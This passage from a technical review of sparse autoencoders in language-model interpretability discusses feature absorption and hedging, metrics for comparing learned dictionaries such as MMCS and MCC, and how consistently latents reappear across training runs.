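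The letter latents for B and M often missed Indonesian verbs with the prefixes *ber-* and *me-*. Of the 327 missed verbs that the probe classified correctly, only seven were cases of absorption. The researchers attribute the rest to the language model's weak representation of the verbs' first letters. Overall, absorption accounted for only 19% of the words that letter latents missed.

Across the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing latent did not start with the letter in question, so these latents also did not fit neatly into a hierarchy of letters and words. In one TopK SAE, the latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens on which it fires start with S. Absorption can thus arise between two concepts that overlap without either containing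 the other.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a close match between letter and latent in only 5% of cases. Many latents responded to a letter near the start of a token, so the latent for B also fired on "getBean". First letters are unusually clear-cut, so the mismatch may well be larger for concepts whose boundaries are a matter of judgement.

### Feature hedging

Even when a general latent exists, its direction may be wrong for a reason other than absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes SAEs that have too few latents to give each feature its own. In these SAEs, a latent that mainly represents one feature also includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent.

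| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Both features have one | Only one feature has one |
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | Usually parent and child | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |
| Parent latent's encoder | Subtracts the child | Adds part of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder | Unchanged | Adds a similar part of the child |

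Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features. The parent $f_1$ is present on 25% of inputs, and the child $f_2$ occurs only alongside it, on 5%. A short calculation explains why the latent mixes them. Let its encoder and decoder both point along $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, and ignore the constant terms. The average reconstruction error is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.25 - 0.05} = 0.5$$

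This gives an angle of about 13°, at which the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. In the trained SAE, this ratio was about a quarter. The mixture raises the reconstruction error on the parent alone from 0 to 0.05, but lowers the error on parent and child together from 1 to 0.55. The average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038.

A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent this, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing them does not make the latent fire more often. When the features were only correlated, a strong enough penalty removed the hedging. When they tended to occur separately, the latent included a negative component of the missing feature.

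To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and then trained the original and the extended version further on the same text. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent those features. The hedging degree measures how far the old decoder directions shift along the new ones, minus the shift expected along random directions. They use the decoder because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged.

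On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536. In one case, a new latent fired on style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute common in such links.

Hedging can raise an absorption score. Suppose no latent represents capitalisation in general, but the latents for names, titles and the starts of sentences each contain part of its direction. A sparse probe might select the latent for names. The projection score would then count a capitalised title as absorption because another latent supplies the direction, even though there is no general latent for it to suppress. This may have happened in the capitalisation study, as Dvořák suggests, but nobody has tested it.

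A latent can also score well on absorption while hedging. In the one-latent example, the latent's activation is 0.97 on the parent alone and 1.20 on the parent and child together. It misses no cases, so it shows no absorption, but it points in the wrong direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that Matryoshka SAEs partly trade absorption for hedging, because their innermost portions act as narrow SAEs.

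### Encoder–decoder asymmetry as a sign

In the toy model of absorption, the cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ for both the parent and the child latent, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. It falls from 1 without absorption to 0.71 with full absorption. A test based on this mismatch would need no labels, so it could cover every latent. One reader of *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* proposed comparing the passages that best match a latent's encoder with those that best match its decoder.

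A mismatch is common in real SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. A set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B had much lower values. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.57. In the toy model, a cosine of 0.8 would correspond to a $\delta$ of 0.75. The average latent is unlikely to be three-quarters absorbed, so something else must contribute to the mismatch.

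One cause of a low cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is ordinary overlap between features, since the encoder must avoid responding to features similar to its own. O'Neill and colleagues found lower encoder-decoder cosines for latents with close neighbours, as this explanation predicts. Overlap and absorption can require identical weights. If two latents have decoder directions $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, an encoder row for the first that does not respond to the second must be perpendicular to $f_1 + f_2$. In the plane of the two features, the only such direction that responds positively to $f_1$ is $f_1 - f_2$, as in full absorption. If the model stored two unrelated concepts in directions this similar, a faithful SAE would need the same encoder.

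Liu and Deng point to another reason a latent's encoder and decoder can have a low cosine similarity, even without absorption. The encoder reads from the model's activations and the decoder writes to them, so a latent can recognise one thing and promote another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoders of many early latents match particular input tokens, while the decoders of many late latents match particular output tokens.

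A high cosine does not rule out absorption either. In a TopK SAE, the parent latent can stay inactive because other latents have larger values. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined tokens on which a more specific latent fired and the parent did not. With 20 active latents per token, the parent's value before selection was positive on 85 to 96% of these tokens. The parent could therefore stay inactive without its encoder completely cancelling its response.

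This test cannot detect hedging, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. *Broken Latents* reports a single-latent SAE that mixed a parent with two children, yet its encoder was nearly identical to its decoder. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and cite a median cosine of 0.94 as evidence that hedging does not explain their results. Hedging would produce such a value, so it could still explain them.

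The distribution of a latent's activations is another possible sign of absorption. In toy SAEs with shared encoder and decoder weights, *Broken Latents* found that latents tracking one feature had a single peak in their activations, while latents mixing features had several. A mixed latent fired strongly when its main feature was present and weakly when only the other feature was. A training method based on this pattern repaired the toy SAEs but had little success on language models, perhaps because the peaks overlap there.

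The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes a causal test that uses another SAE, trained on a nearby layer or on the same layer with a different seed. Silencing a latent that contains both $f_1$ and $f_2$ should affect the other SAE's latents for both features, while silencing one that contains only $f_2$ should affect just the latent for $f_2$. The shared effect would identify pairs in which one latent's direction contains the other's. But if a mathematics feature had split into "algebra" and "geometry" latents, those would also share an effect, on the other SAE's latent for mathematics. The test also requires the other SAE to have separate latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$, which it may not if it has absorbed them in the same way.

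## How two dictionaries are compared

Comparing two SAEs requires a rule for deciding which latents correspond. Latents can't be matched by position because their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the encoder rows and decoder columns in the same way doesn't change what the SAE does, so a sensible score must treat the shuffled copy as identical to the original. Most scores therefore start from the cosine similarity between every latent in one dictionary and every latent in the other, but they differ in how they reduce these similarities to a single number.

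### Mean maximum cosine similarity

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge introduced MMCS in December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether an SAE recovers features that the researcher has planted in artificial data. For each true feature they found the most similar learned direction, then averaged these similarities. For two dictionaries $X$ and $Y$, the formula is

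$$\mathrm{MMCS}(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_{y \in Y}\cos(x, y)$$

where $|X|$ is the number of directions in $X$. The average runs over $X$ only. With the true features as $X$, the score falls when the SAE has missed a feature, but surplus latents do not affect it.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so the Conjecture team compared learned dictionaries of different sizes, with the smaller one as $X$. They reasoned that only one set of features is correct, so two dictionaries with enough latents should both contain it and therefore agree. Dictionaries can be wrong in many different ways, and one that is too small must blend features or omit some. The team therefore expected agreement to peak when the smaller dictionary had the right size, and on the artificial data it did. On a small language model the pattern was much fainter, and one of the researchers later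 suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough. The reasoning also does not account for absorption, which both dictionaries can share.

Other researchers then used the score on SAEs of equal width. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, credit Braun and colleagues (2024) with using it to compare training runs. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, compared SAEs for single layers with SAEs trained on several neighbouring layers, averaging over the single-layer latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) measures agreement between seeds the same way, but expands the abbreviation as "mean min cosine similarity".

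The direction of the comparison is easy to get wrong. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, credit the 2022 post but average over the learned dictionary, which reverses the original comparison. Their version lowers the score for latents that resemble no true feature, but not for true features that no latent represents. They also apply MMCS within a single dictionary, as the nearest-neighbour measure of splitting described earlier. An MMCS value is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states what was compared and in which direction.

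### One-to-one matching

Under MMCS, several latents in $X$ can share one nearest neighbour in $Y$. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by using each latent at most once. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it for dictionaries $A$ and $B$ as

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

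Here $n$ is the width of the smaller dictionary and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of $n$ latents. The name comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. Despite its name, this version uses cosine similarities between directions, not correlations across data.

Two dictionaries with three latents each can be matched one-to-one in six ways, few enough to check by hand. With thousands of latents, there are far too many pairings to check. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity without trying them all, but its running time grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary width, whereas MMCS needs only the largest entry in each row of the similarity matrix.

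Song and colleagues distinguish two uses of the formula. PW-MCC, the pairwise version, compares the dictionaries from two training runs. GT-MCC compares a learned dictionary with the ground truth, so it can be computed only for synthetic data.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose one run learns the directions $A_1 = (1, 0)$, $A_2 = (0.98, 0.20)$ and $A_3 = (0, 1)$, and another learns $B_1 = (1, 0)$, $B_2 = (0, 1)$ and $B_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$. All have length 1 to within rounding. Their cosine similarities are:

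| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| $A_2$ | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| $A_3$ | 0 | 1.00 | −0.80 |

MMCS from $A$ to $B$ averages the largest value in each row, which gives $(1.00 + 0.98 + 1.00)/3 = 0.99$. MMCS from $B$ to $A$ averages the largest value in each column, which gives $(1.00 + 1.00 + 0.60)/3 = 0.87$. The second score is lower because no latent in $A$ closely resembles $B_3$. $B_3$ doesn't affect the first score because every latent in $A$ is closer to another latent in $B$.

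The matched score is 0.86. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are nearly duplicates and share $B_1$ as their nearest neighbour, but only one of them can be matched to it. Pairing $A_1$ with $B_1$ and $A_2$ with $B_3$ gives an average of $(1.00 + 0.43 + 1.00)/3 = 0.81$. Pairing $A_2$ with $B_1$ and $A_1$ with $B_3$ gives $(0.98 + 0.60 + 1.00)/3 = 0.86$, so the algorithm uses the second pairing.

The best pairing thus separates $A_1$ from $B_1$, although they are identical. The algorithm maximises total similarity, so it doesn't always pair a latent with its closest counterpart. This seems to matter little in large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs of 32,768 latents and found that the vast majority of latents had the same similarity under one-to-one matching as when matched to their closest counterpart. They still prefer one-to-one matching in principle.

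### Choices that change the score

MCC ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, while the usual MMCS does not. With absolute values, $B_3$ in the example would have a similarity of 0.80 to $A_3$, and MMCS from $B$ to $A$ would rise from 0.87 to 0.93. Ignoring the sign is reasonable when a feature can take positive and negative values, as in the synthetic data of Song and colleagues, because a direction and its opposite then describe the same feature. In a ReLU SAE, activations are never negative, so two latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction in opposite ways, and treating them as equivalent overstates their similarity.

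Most scores use only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also match the encoders, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested whether an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, makes dictionaries more consistent. They trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds and compared them under several rules.

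| Score | No weight penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity to the nearest latent | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Latents with a neighbour above 0.7 | 48% | 43% |
| Latents shared in both encoder and decoder | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| The same, among "alive" latents | 1.7% | 22.5% |

The penalty makes consistency slightly worse on the two decoder-only scores but improves it at least sevenfold under the stricter rule. This may be because the edge pixels of these images are almost always blank. Training barely changes the encoder weights for such pixels, so without a penalty they keep their random starting values and make the encoders of two runs look different. If so, part of the improvement would come from removing noise that never affected the SAE's behaviour.

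An average also doesn't show how the similarities are distributed. If half of the latents have a perfect counterpart and the rest reach only 0.3, the mean is 0.65. The mean is the same if every latent has a counterpart at 0.65, but then no latents pass a threshold of 0.7, compared with half in the first case. Paulo and Belrose found two separate clusters, of well-matched and poorly matched latents, which makes the share of latents above a threshold more informative than the mean. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean, the median and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

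The threshold of 0.7 is a convention that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) takes from Leask and colleagues. Their stitching experiments needed a lower threshold for Gemma Scope. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, which is far too close to be a coincidence in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but latents this similar can still differ in meaning. Paulo and Belrose show one pair at 0.75 in which both latents fire on percent signs, and one at 0.44 in which one latent fires on abbreviations in legal citations and the other on punctuation marks. They selected the poorly matched examples for having a good explanation in one run and a bad one in the other, so these pairs illustrate the threshold but don't test it.

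Dead latents usually lower a score. They get no training signal from the reconstruction, so they may keep their random starting directions. If a fifth of the latents are dead and match at 0.10, while the others match at 0.80, the average is 0.66. Dead latents can raise the score when two SAEs have the same seed, since they may share starting directions and match perfectly. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one seed, and they warn that this probably explains some of the reported agreement between SAEs for adjacent layers.

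Removing dead latents changes the denominator, which can make an improvement look larger than it is. On activations from the language model Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook report that the L2 penalty raised the share of alive latents that pass the strict test from below 2% to about 35%. But the penalised SAE they used for steering had only 1,699 alive latents, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. These figures imply that the number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage did, from at most 330 to roughly 600. They also define "alive" in an unusual way, counting a latent if its encoder and decoder have a cosine similarity above 0.1, whether or not it fires. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead sets a minimum firing rate for some of its analyses, and reports shares of all latents unless marked live-only.

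A plain average counts a latent that fires once in a million tokens as much as one that fires on every tenth token. Frequent latents tend to match better, so weighting by frequency raises the score. Song and colleagues give results by frequency band for one TopK SAE. The plain average from these bands is 0.83, and weighting each band by how often its latents fire would give about 0.9. The weighted average describes the latents that fire on a typical token, while the plain average is more relevant to someone looking for a rare concept. Song and colleagues recommend reporting consistency together with firing frequency.

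When the widths differ, MCC averages over the smaller dictionary and leaves out the surplus latents. Without $A_2$, the example above would have an MCC of 1.00, even though $B_3$ would still have no good counterpart. Extra width can therefore affect the two versions of MCC differently. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, SAEs with 160 latents were trained on data with 80 true features. GT-MCC was 0.95 because it included only the 80 latents that best matched the true features. PW-MCC was 0.77 because it included all 160, and the surplus latents varied from run to run.

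With more than two runs, researchers must also decide how often a latent has to reappear to count as stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates, for each latent in an anchor run, the probability that another run contains a direction within the threshold. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* calls a latent stable if it has a match in every other run, unstable if it has a match in none, and leaves the rest unlabelled. Under this second definition, the result depends on the number of runs. If every latent had an independent 50% chance of reappearing in each run, 25% would be stable across two further runs and about 6% across four.

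### Comparing activations and effects

Two latents can point in the same direction but fire on different inputs. Absorption in only one of two runs has this effect. Take the earlier case of a parent feature on 25% of inputs and a child that occurs only alongside it, on 5%. If one run learns both features faithfully and the other has full absorption, the matched latents compare as follows:

| Matched pair | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Correlation of activations |
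|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latents | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Child latents | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The parent latents have identical decoder directions, but one of them misses a fifth of its cases. Every value in the table exceeds 0.7, so both pairs would count as shared even under the strict rule for encoders and decoders. Two runs can therefore have a high share of matched latents even when absorption occurs in only one of them. The mean decoder similarity falls from 1.00 to 0.85, but the drop does not show why.

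To compare activations, a researcher runs both SAEs on the same inputs and correlates the two lists of values for each pair of latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) did this for SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that links images with text. It used three scores: the cosine similarity of decoder directions, the cosine similarity of activation strengths across 50,000 images, and the Pearson correlation of activations. It computed each score under two pairings, one based on decoder directions and one on activation strengths. For ReLU SAEs, the results were:

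| Score | Paired by decoder | Paired by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | 0.525 | 0.496 |
| Activation strengths | 0.595 | 0.615 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The choice of pairing made little difference and did not change the ranking of designs. The choice of score mattered more, so a value of 0.6 on one score cannot be compared with 0.6 on another. *Beyond SAEs* uses MCC to mean the Pearson correlation, not the matched cosine similarity that Song and colleagues define.

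Activation scores depend on the sample of inputs. The correlation is a poor estimate for a latent that fires on only three inputs, and it is undefined for one that never fires. Decoder scores avoid this problem because they are computed from the weights alone.

Neither method tests whether two latents affect the model in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this by silencing each latent in a matched pair and comparing the effects on the output. It recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have high decoder similarity. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

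Two dictionaries can contain the same information without any matching latents. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the same plane as $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, but every direction in one pair is at least 45° from every direction in the other. Song and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries can be equivalent more broadly, in function or in the space that a group of latents spans. They start with individual directions because these are easier to measure and have a firmer basis in theory.

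### The level expected by chance

Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero, because the nearest of many random directions will be somewhat similar. Lawson and colleagues note that the cosine similarity between two random directions in $d$ dimensions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The largest of $N$ such values lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the expected similarity to the nearest of $N$ random directions is about

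$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

For an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, where $d$ is 2,304, the formula gives a chance level of 0.10, slightly above the true value, which is closer to 0.09. Absolute cosine similarities have almost the same chance level, since ignoring the sign only doubles the number of candidates.

Chance can account for more of the score in small models. With 16,384 latents and the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, the formula gives 0.19. Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised SAEs averaged at most 0.32 on that model, so more than half of their score could be chance. In the two-dimensional example, three random directions would reach 0.61 on average. Jedryszek and Crook also give a random baseline of 0.035 for 512 dimensions, which is much lower because it averages the absolute similarity over all pairs. They use it correctly to judge how much the latents within one dictionary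 overlap, but it would be the wrong baseline for MMCS, which keeps only the best match for each latent.

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but real activations are not. Lawson and colleagues found that directions within one SAE were more similar to one another than random vectors are. In their SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which covers all layers at once, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.25, while the formula gives 0.10 for a dictionary of that width. Splitting may explain some of this excess, but uneven activations would also produce it.

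Unevenly distributed activations can raise the similarity that two SAEs reach by chance, without having learned any of the same concepts. Activation vectors often share a common component. If every decoder direction has a component of 0.5 along one axis and is otherwise random, two of them will have a similarity of 0.25 on average. Activations may also vary mainly within a small part of the space. If 65,536 directions were random within 200 of the 2,304 dimensions, a direction's nearest match would have a similarity of about 0.3 instead of 0.10.

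A fairer baseline uses SAEs trained the same way on activations that lack the structure of interest. For instance, a researcher could train two SAEs on a language model with random weights and measure how well they agree. This pair would have the same width, training method and text as the real pair, though its activations may be uneven in a different way. Real SAEs can score surprisingly little above such a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAE quality metrics were broadly similar for random and trained models.

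## What agreement between runs shows

When two runs score well above chance, their dictionaries share some directions, though researchers disagree about how much two runs usually share. This overlap is not enough to conclude that the shared directions are features of the model or that the others are accidents of training.

### Nine runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents under a strict rule that requires both encoder and decoder to match.

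After seven more runs, making nine SAEs in total, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly with each additional run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

Agreement was lower still in a larger model. Two runs of an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Width probably explains part of the drop, since wider SAEs also agreed less on Pythia-160M. Letting more latents fire on each input lowered agreement too, while longer training raised it.

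Paulo and Belrose use these trends to argue that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement. If it were, agreement should fall whenever absorption rises. This holds for width but not for the other two settings. A higher L0 reduces both absorption and agreement, while longer training increases both. The argument assumes that absorption makes runs differ, but absorption could be common without lowering agreement if every run absorbs the same features.

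Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent in two of the SAEs, and the researchers tested how well each explanation predicted which passages activate the latent. Latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of them fires on definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its partner in the other run has a similarity of 0.27 and fires on punctuation and short connecting words. A single run therefore misses recognisable concepts that appear in another. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

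These SAEs used TopK. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of latents recur in ReLU SAEs for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute this partly to the design and partly to smaller dictionaries. Size is a doubtful explanation for one of those studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Its ReLU SAEs started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still alive after training in the one examined most closely.

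### A uniqueness theorem and its conditions

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that runs can agree closely with the right autoencoder design, and that TopK is the best of those they tested. Their theoretical case rests on a 2015 theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer about data in which every input is an exact sum of at most $k$ dictionary directions.

The theorem requires the dictionary to satisfy the spark condition, under which two different combinations of at most $k$ directions never produce the same vector. Equivalently, every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. If the data also contain a sufficiently varied set of examples, any two such dictionaries that reconstruct those examples exactly, with at most $k$ active latents per example, must be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. This is true even when there are more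 directions than dimensions.

The spark condition alone is not very demanding. It needs at least $2k$ dimensions, and a model with 768 dimensions has plenty of room for a $k$ of 20. Exact reconstruction is much harder, because SAEs for language models always leave some error. The theorem's guarantee also uses a very large number of examples,

$$n = k\binom{d_{\mathrm{sae}}}{k}^2$$

where $d_{\mathrm{sae}}$ is the number of latents. With 16 latents and a $k$ of 3, this is 940,800. With 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 20, it is about $10^{133}$, while Song and colleagues trained their SAEs of that size on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not promise it.

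To connect the theorem with TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues assume a round-trip property. Given the sum of any $k$ decoder directions with chosen strengths, the encoder should return exactly those strengths. They prove that this property implies the spark condition.

An ordinary SAE can't fully have the property when $k$ is at least 2 and the SAE has more latents than dimensions. Each latent would have to return its own strength correctly whichever other latent was active, so its encoder row would have to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction. In a space of $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ latents can meet this condition. A TopK SAE can therefore only approximate the ideal that the theorem describes, and the theorem doesn't show how close training comes to that ideal.

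### The test in eight dimensions

Song and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active on each input. They trained SAEs with 16 latents, using five seeds. The TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97 and the standard ReLU SAEs 0.63. Agreement between runs, measured by PW-MCC, followed the same course as GT-MCC during training and ended at similar values.

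With only eight dimensions, however, even two sets of 16 random directions would have an MCC of roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE did hardly better than chance. TopK's score of 0.97 is still a clear success.

The comparison may also have put the standard SAE at a disadvantage. The features' strengths came from a normal distribution, so half were negative. A ReLU latent can only add its direction, so covering both signs takes two latents pointing in opposite directions, and the standard SAE had only one latent per feature. In Song and colleagues' theoretical account, the TopK encoder selects the largest values by magnitude and keeps their signs. If the simulation used the same encoder, part of TopK's lead came from its ability to represent negative strengths.

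*Beyond SAEs* reports a simulation that avoids both problems, with 768 dimensions and strengths that are always positive. On average, 60 features were active on each input. The table gives the matched similarity between the learned directions and the true ones when all features were equally common.

| Number of features | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| about 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
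| about 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Here ReLU does at least as well as TopK at every size, and TopK's last score is close to the chance level of about 0.15. TopK always uses exactly 60 latents, which suits this data poorly because the number of active features varied between inputs. Even so, TopK's advantage in eight dimensions does not carry over to all synthetic data.

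### Agreement on language models

Song and colleagues also trained seven SAE designs on two language models. The SAEs for Pythia-160M had 16,384 latents and three seeds, and those for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents and two seeds. The table gives each design's highest PW-MCC across sparsity settings.

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
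| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

In the TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, the average similarity between runs was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent latents. The rarest latents are therefore the least likely to reappear when the SAE is retrained, which matters to anyone who wants to detect an unusual behaviour.

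To test whether similar directions also have similar meanings, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to explain both latents in a matched pair and rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Each average covers 20 pairs.

This is good evidence that latents with similar directions tend to have what people would recognise as similar meanings. But each explanation came from the ten passages on which the latent fired most strongly, so two "mammal" latents could receive the same explanation even if one of them never fired on pigs.

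### Why the two studies rank TopK differently

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agree more between runs than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the confusion arises because Song and colleagues cite the 30% figure as a result for standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose's main experiments used TopK. The rest comes mostly from differences in how the two teams scored and selected their SAEs.

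Paulo and Belrose count the latents that pass their strict rule, while Song and colleagues average decoder similarity over the whole dictionary, including dead latents. In Song and colleagues' standard SAE for Pythia-160M, many latents rarely or never fired, and the similarities had a peak near zero. If its dead latents had a similarity of 0 and its live ones averaged 0.82, the average for TopK, 43% of its latents would have to be dead to give an overall score of 0.47. Song and colleagues don't give the actual share, but they say that the least active latents pulled the average down. The standard SAE could therefore rank last even if its live latents agreed about as well as TopK's.

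Song and colleagues also selected the most consistent setting for each design, so the SAEs they compared differed in sparsity and reconstruction error. For TopK on Pythia-160M, they selected $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose had found that TopK SAEs agree more at a lower $k$, so 0.82 is a favourable figure for TopK.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* makes a direct comparison at similar sparsity, using SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. It counts a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a counterpart with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, and as unstable if at most 5% do.

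| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At an L0 of about 60, ReLU is far more stable than TopK but reconstructs less well. ReLU is also more stable when the two reconstruct equally well. The second ReLU SAE and the first TopK SAE both explain about 86% of the variance, and the ReLU SAE has more stable latents, though nearly three times as many are active. These results support Paulo and Belrose's ranking when few latents are dead. Song and colleagues' ranking holds for whole dictionaries under their training method, in which ReLU wasted many latents. The models also differ between studies, and none of the three studies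 applies both kinds of score to the same ReLU and TopK SAEs.

### What stable and unstable latents do

The main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 TopK SAEs with a $k$ of 64. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents recurred either very often or almost never.

To compare the two groups, the researchers silenced randomly chosen latents and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on the model's prediction of the next token. Stable latents fire more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, so the researchers silenced four times as many unstable latents, which more than made up for the difference. Silencing the unstable latents still had only a small effect on both measures, while silencing the stable ones did much more harm.

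The explanations for stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. Unstable latents thus tended to respond to fragments of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, and stable ones to expressions such as "no longer". GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

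Most of the latents that matter recur across runs, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to explain the model's typical behaviour. The results are less reassuring for rare behaviours, because the damage is an average over ordinary text. A latent that matters greatly on one passage in a million would therefore appear unimportant.

More training does not make every latent stable. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The share also varies between models and layers. Among SAEs with 65,536 latents, it was about 2% in three layers of Gemma 2 2B but 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M.

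Stability can reveal what explanations miss. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, yet automatic explanations could still score highly. A latent with a plausible explanation therefore may not recur in another run.

### Methods that raise agreement

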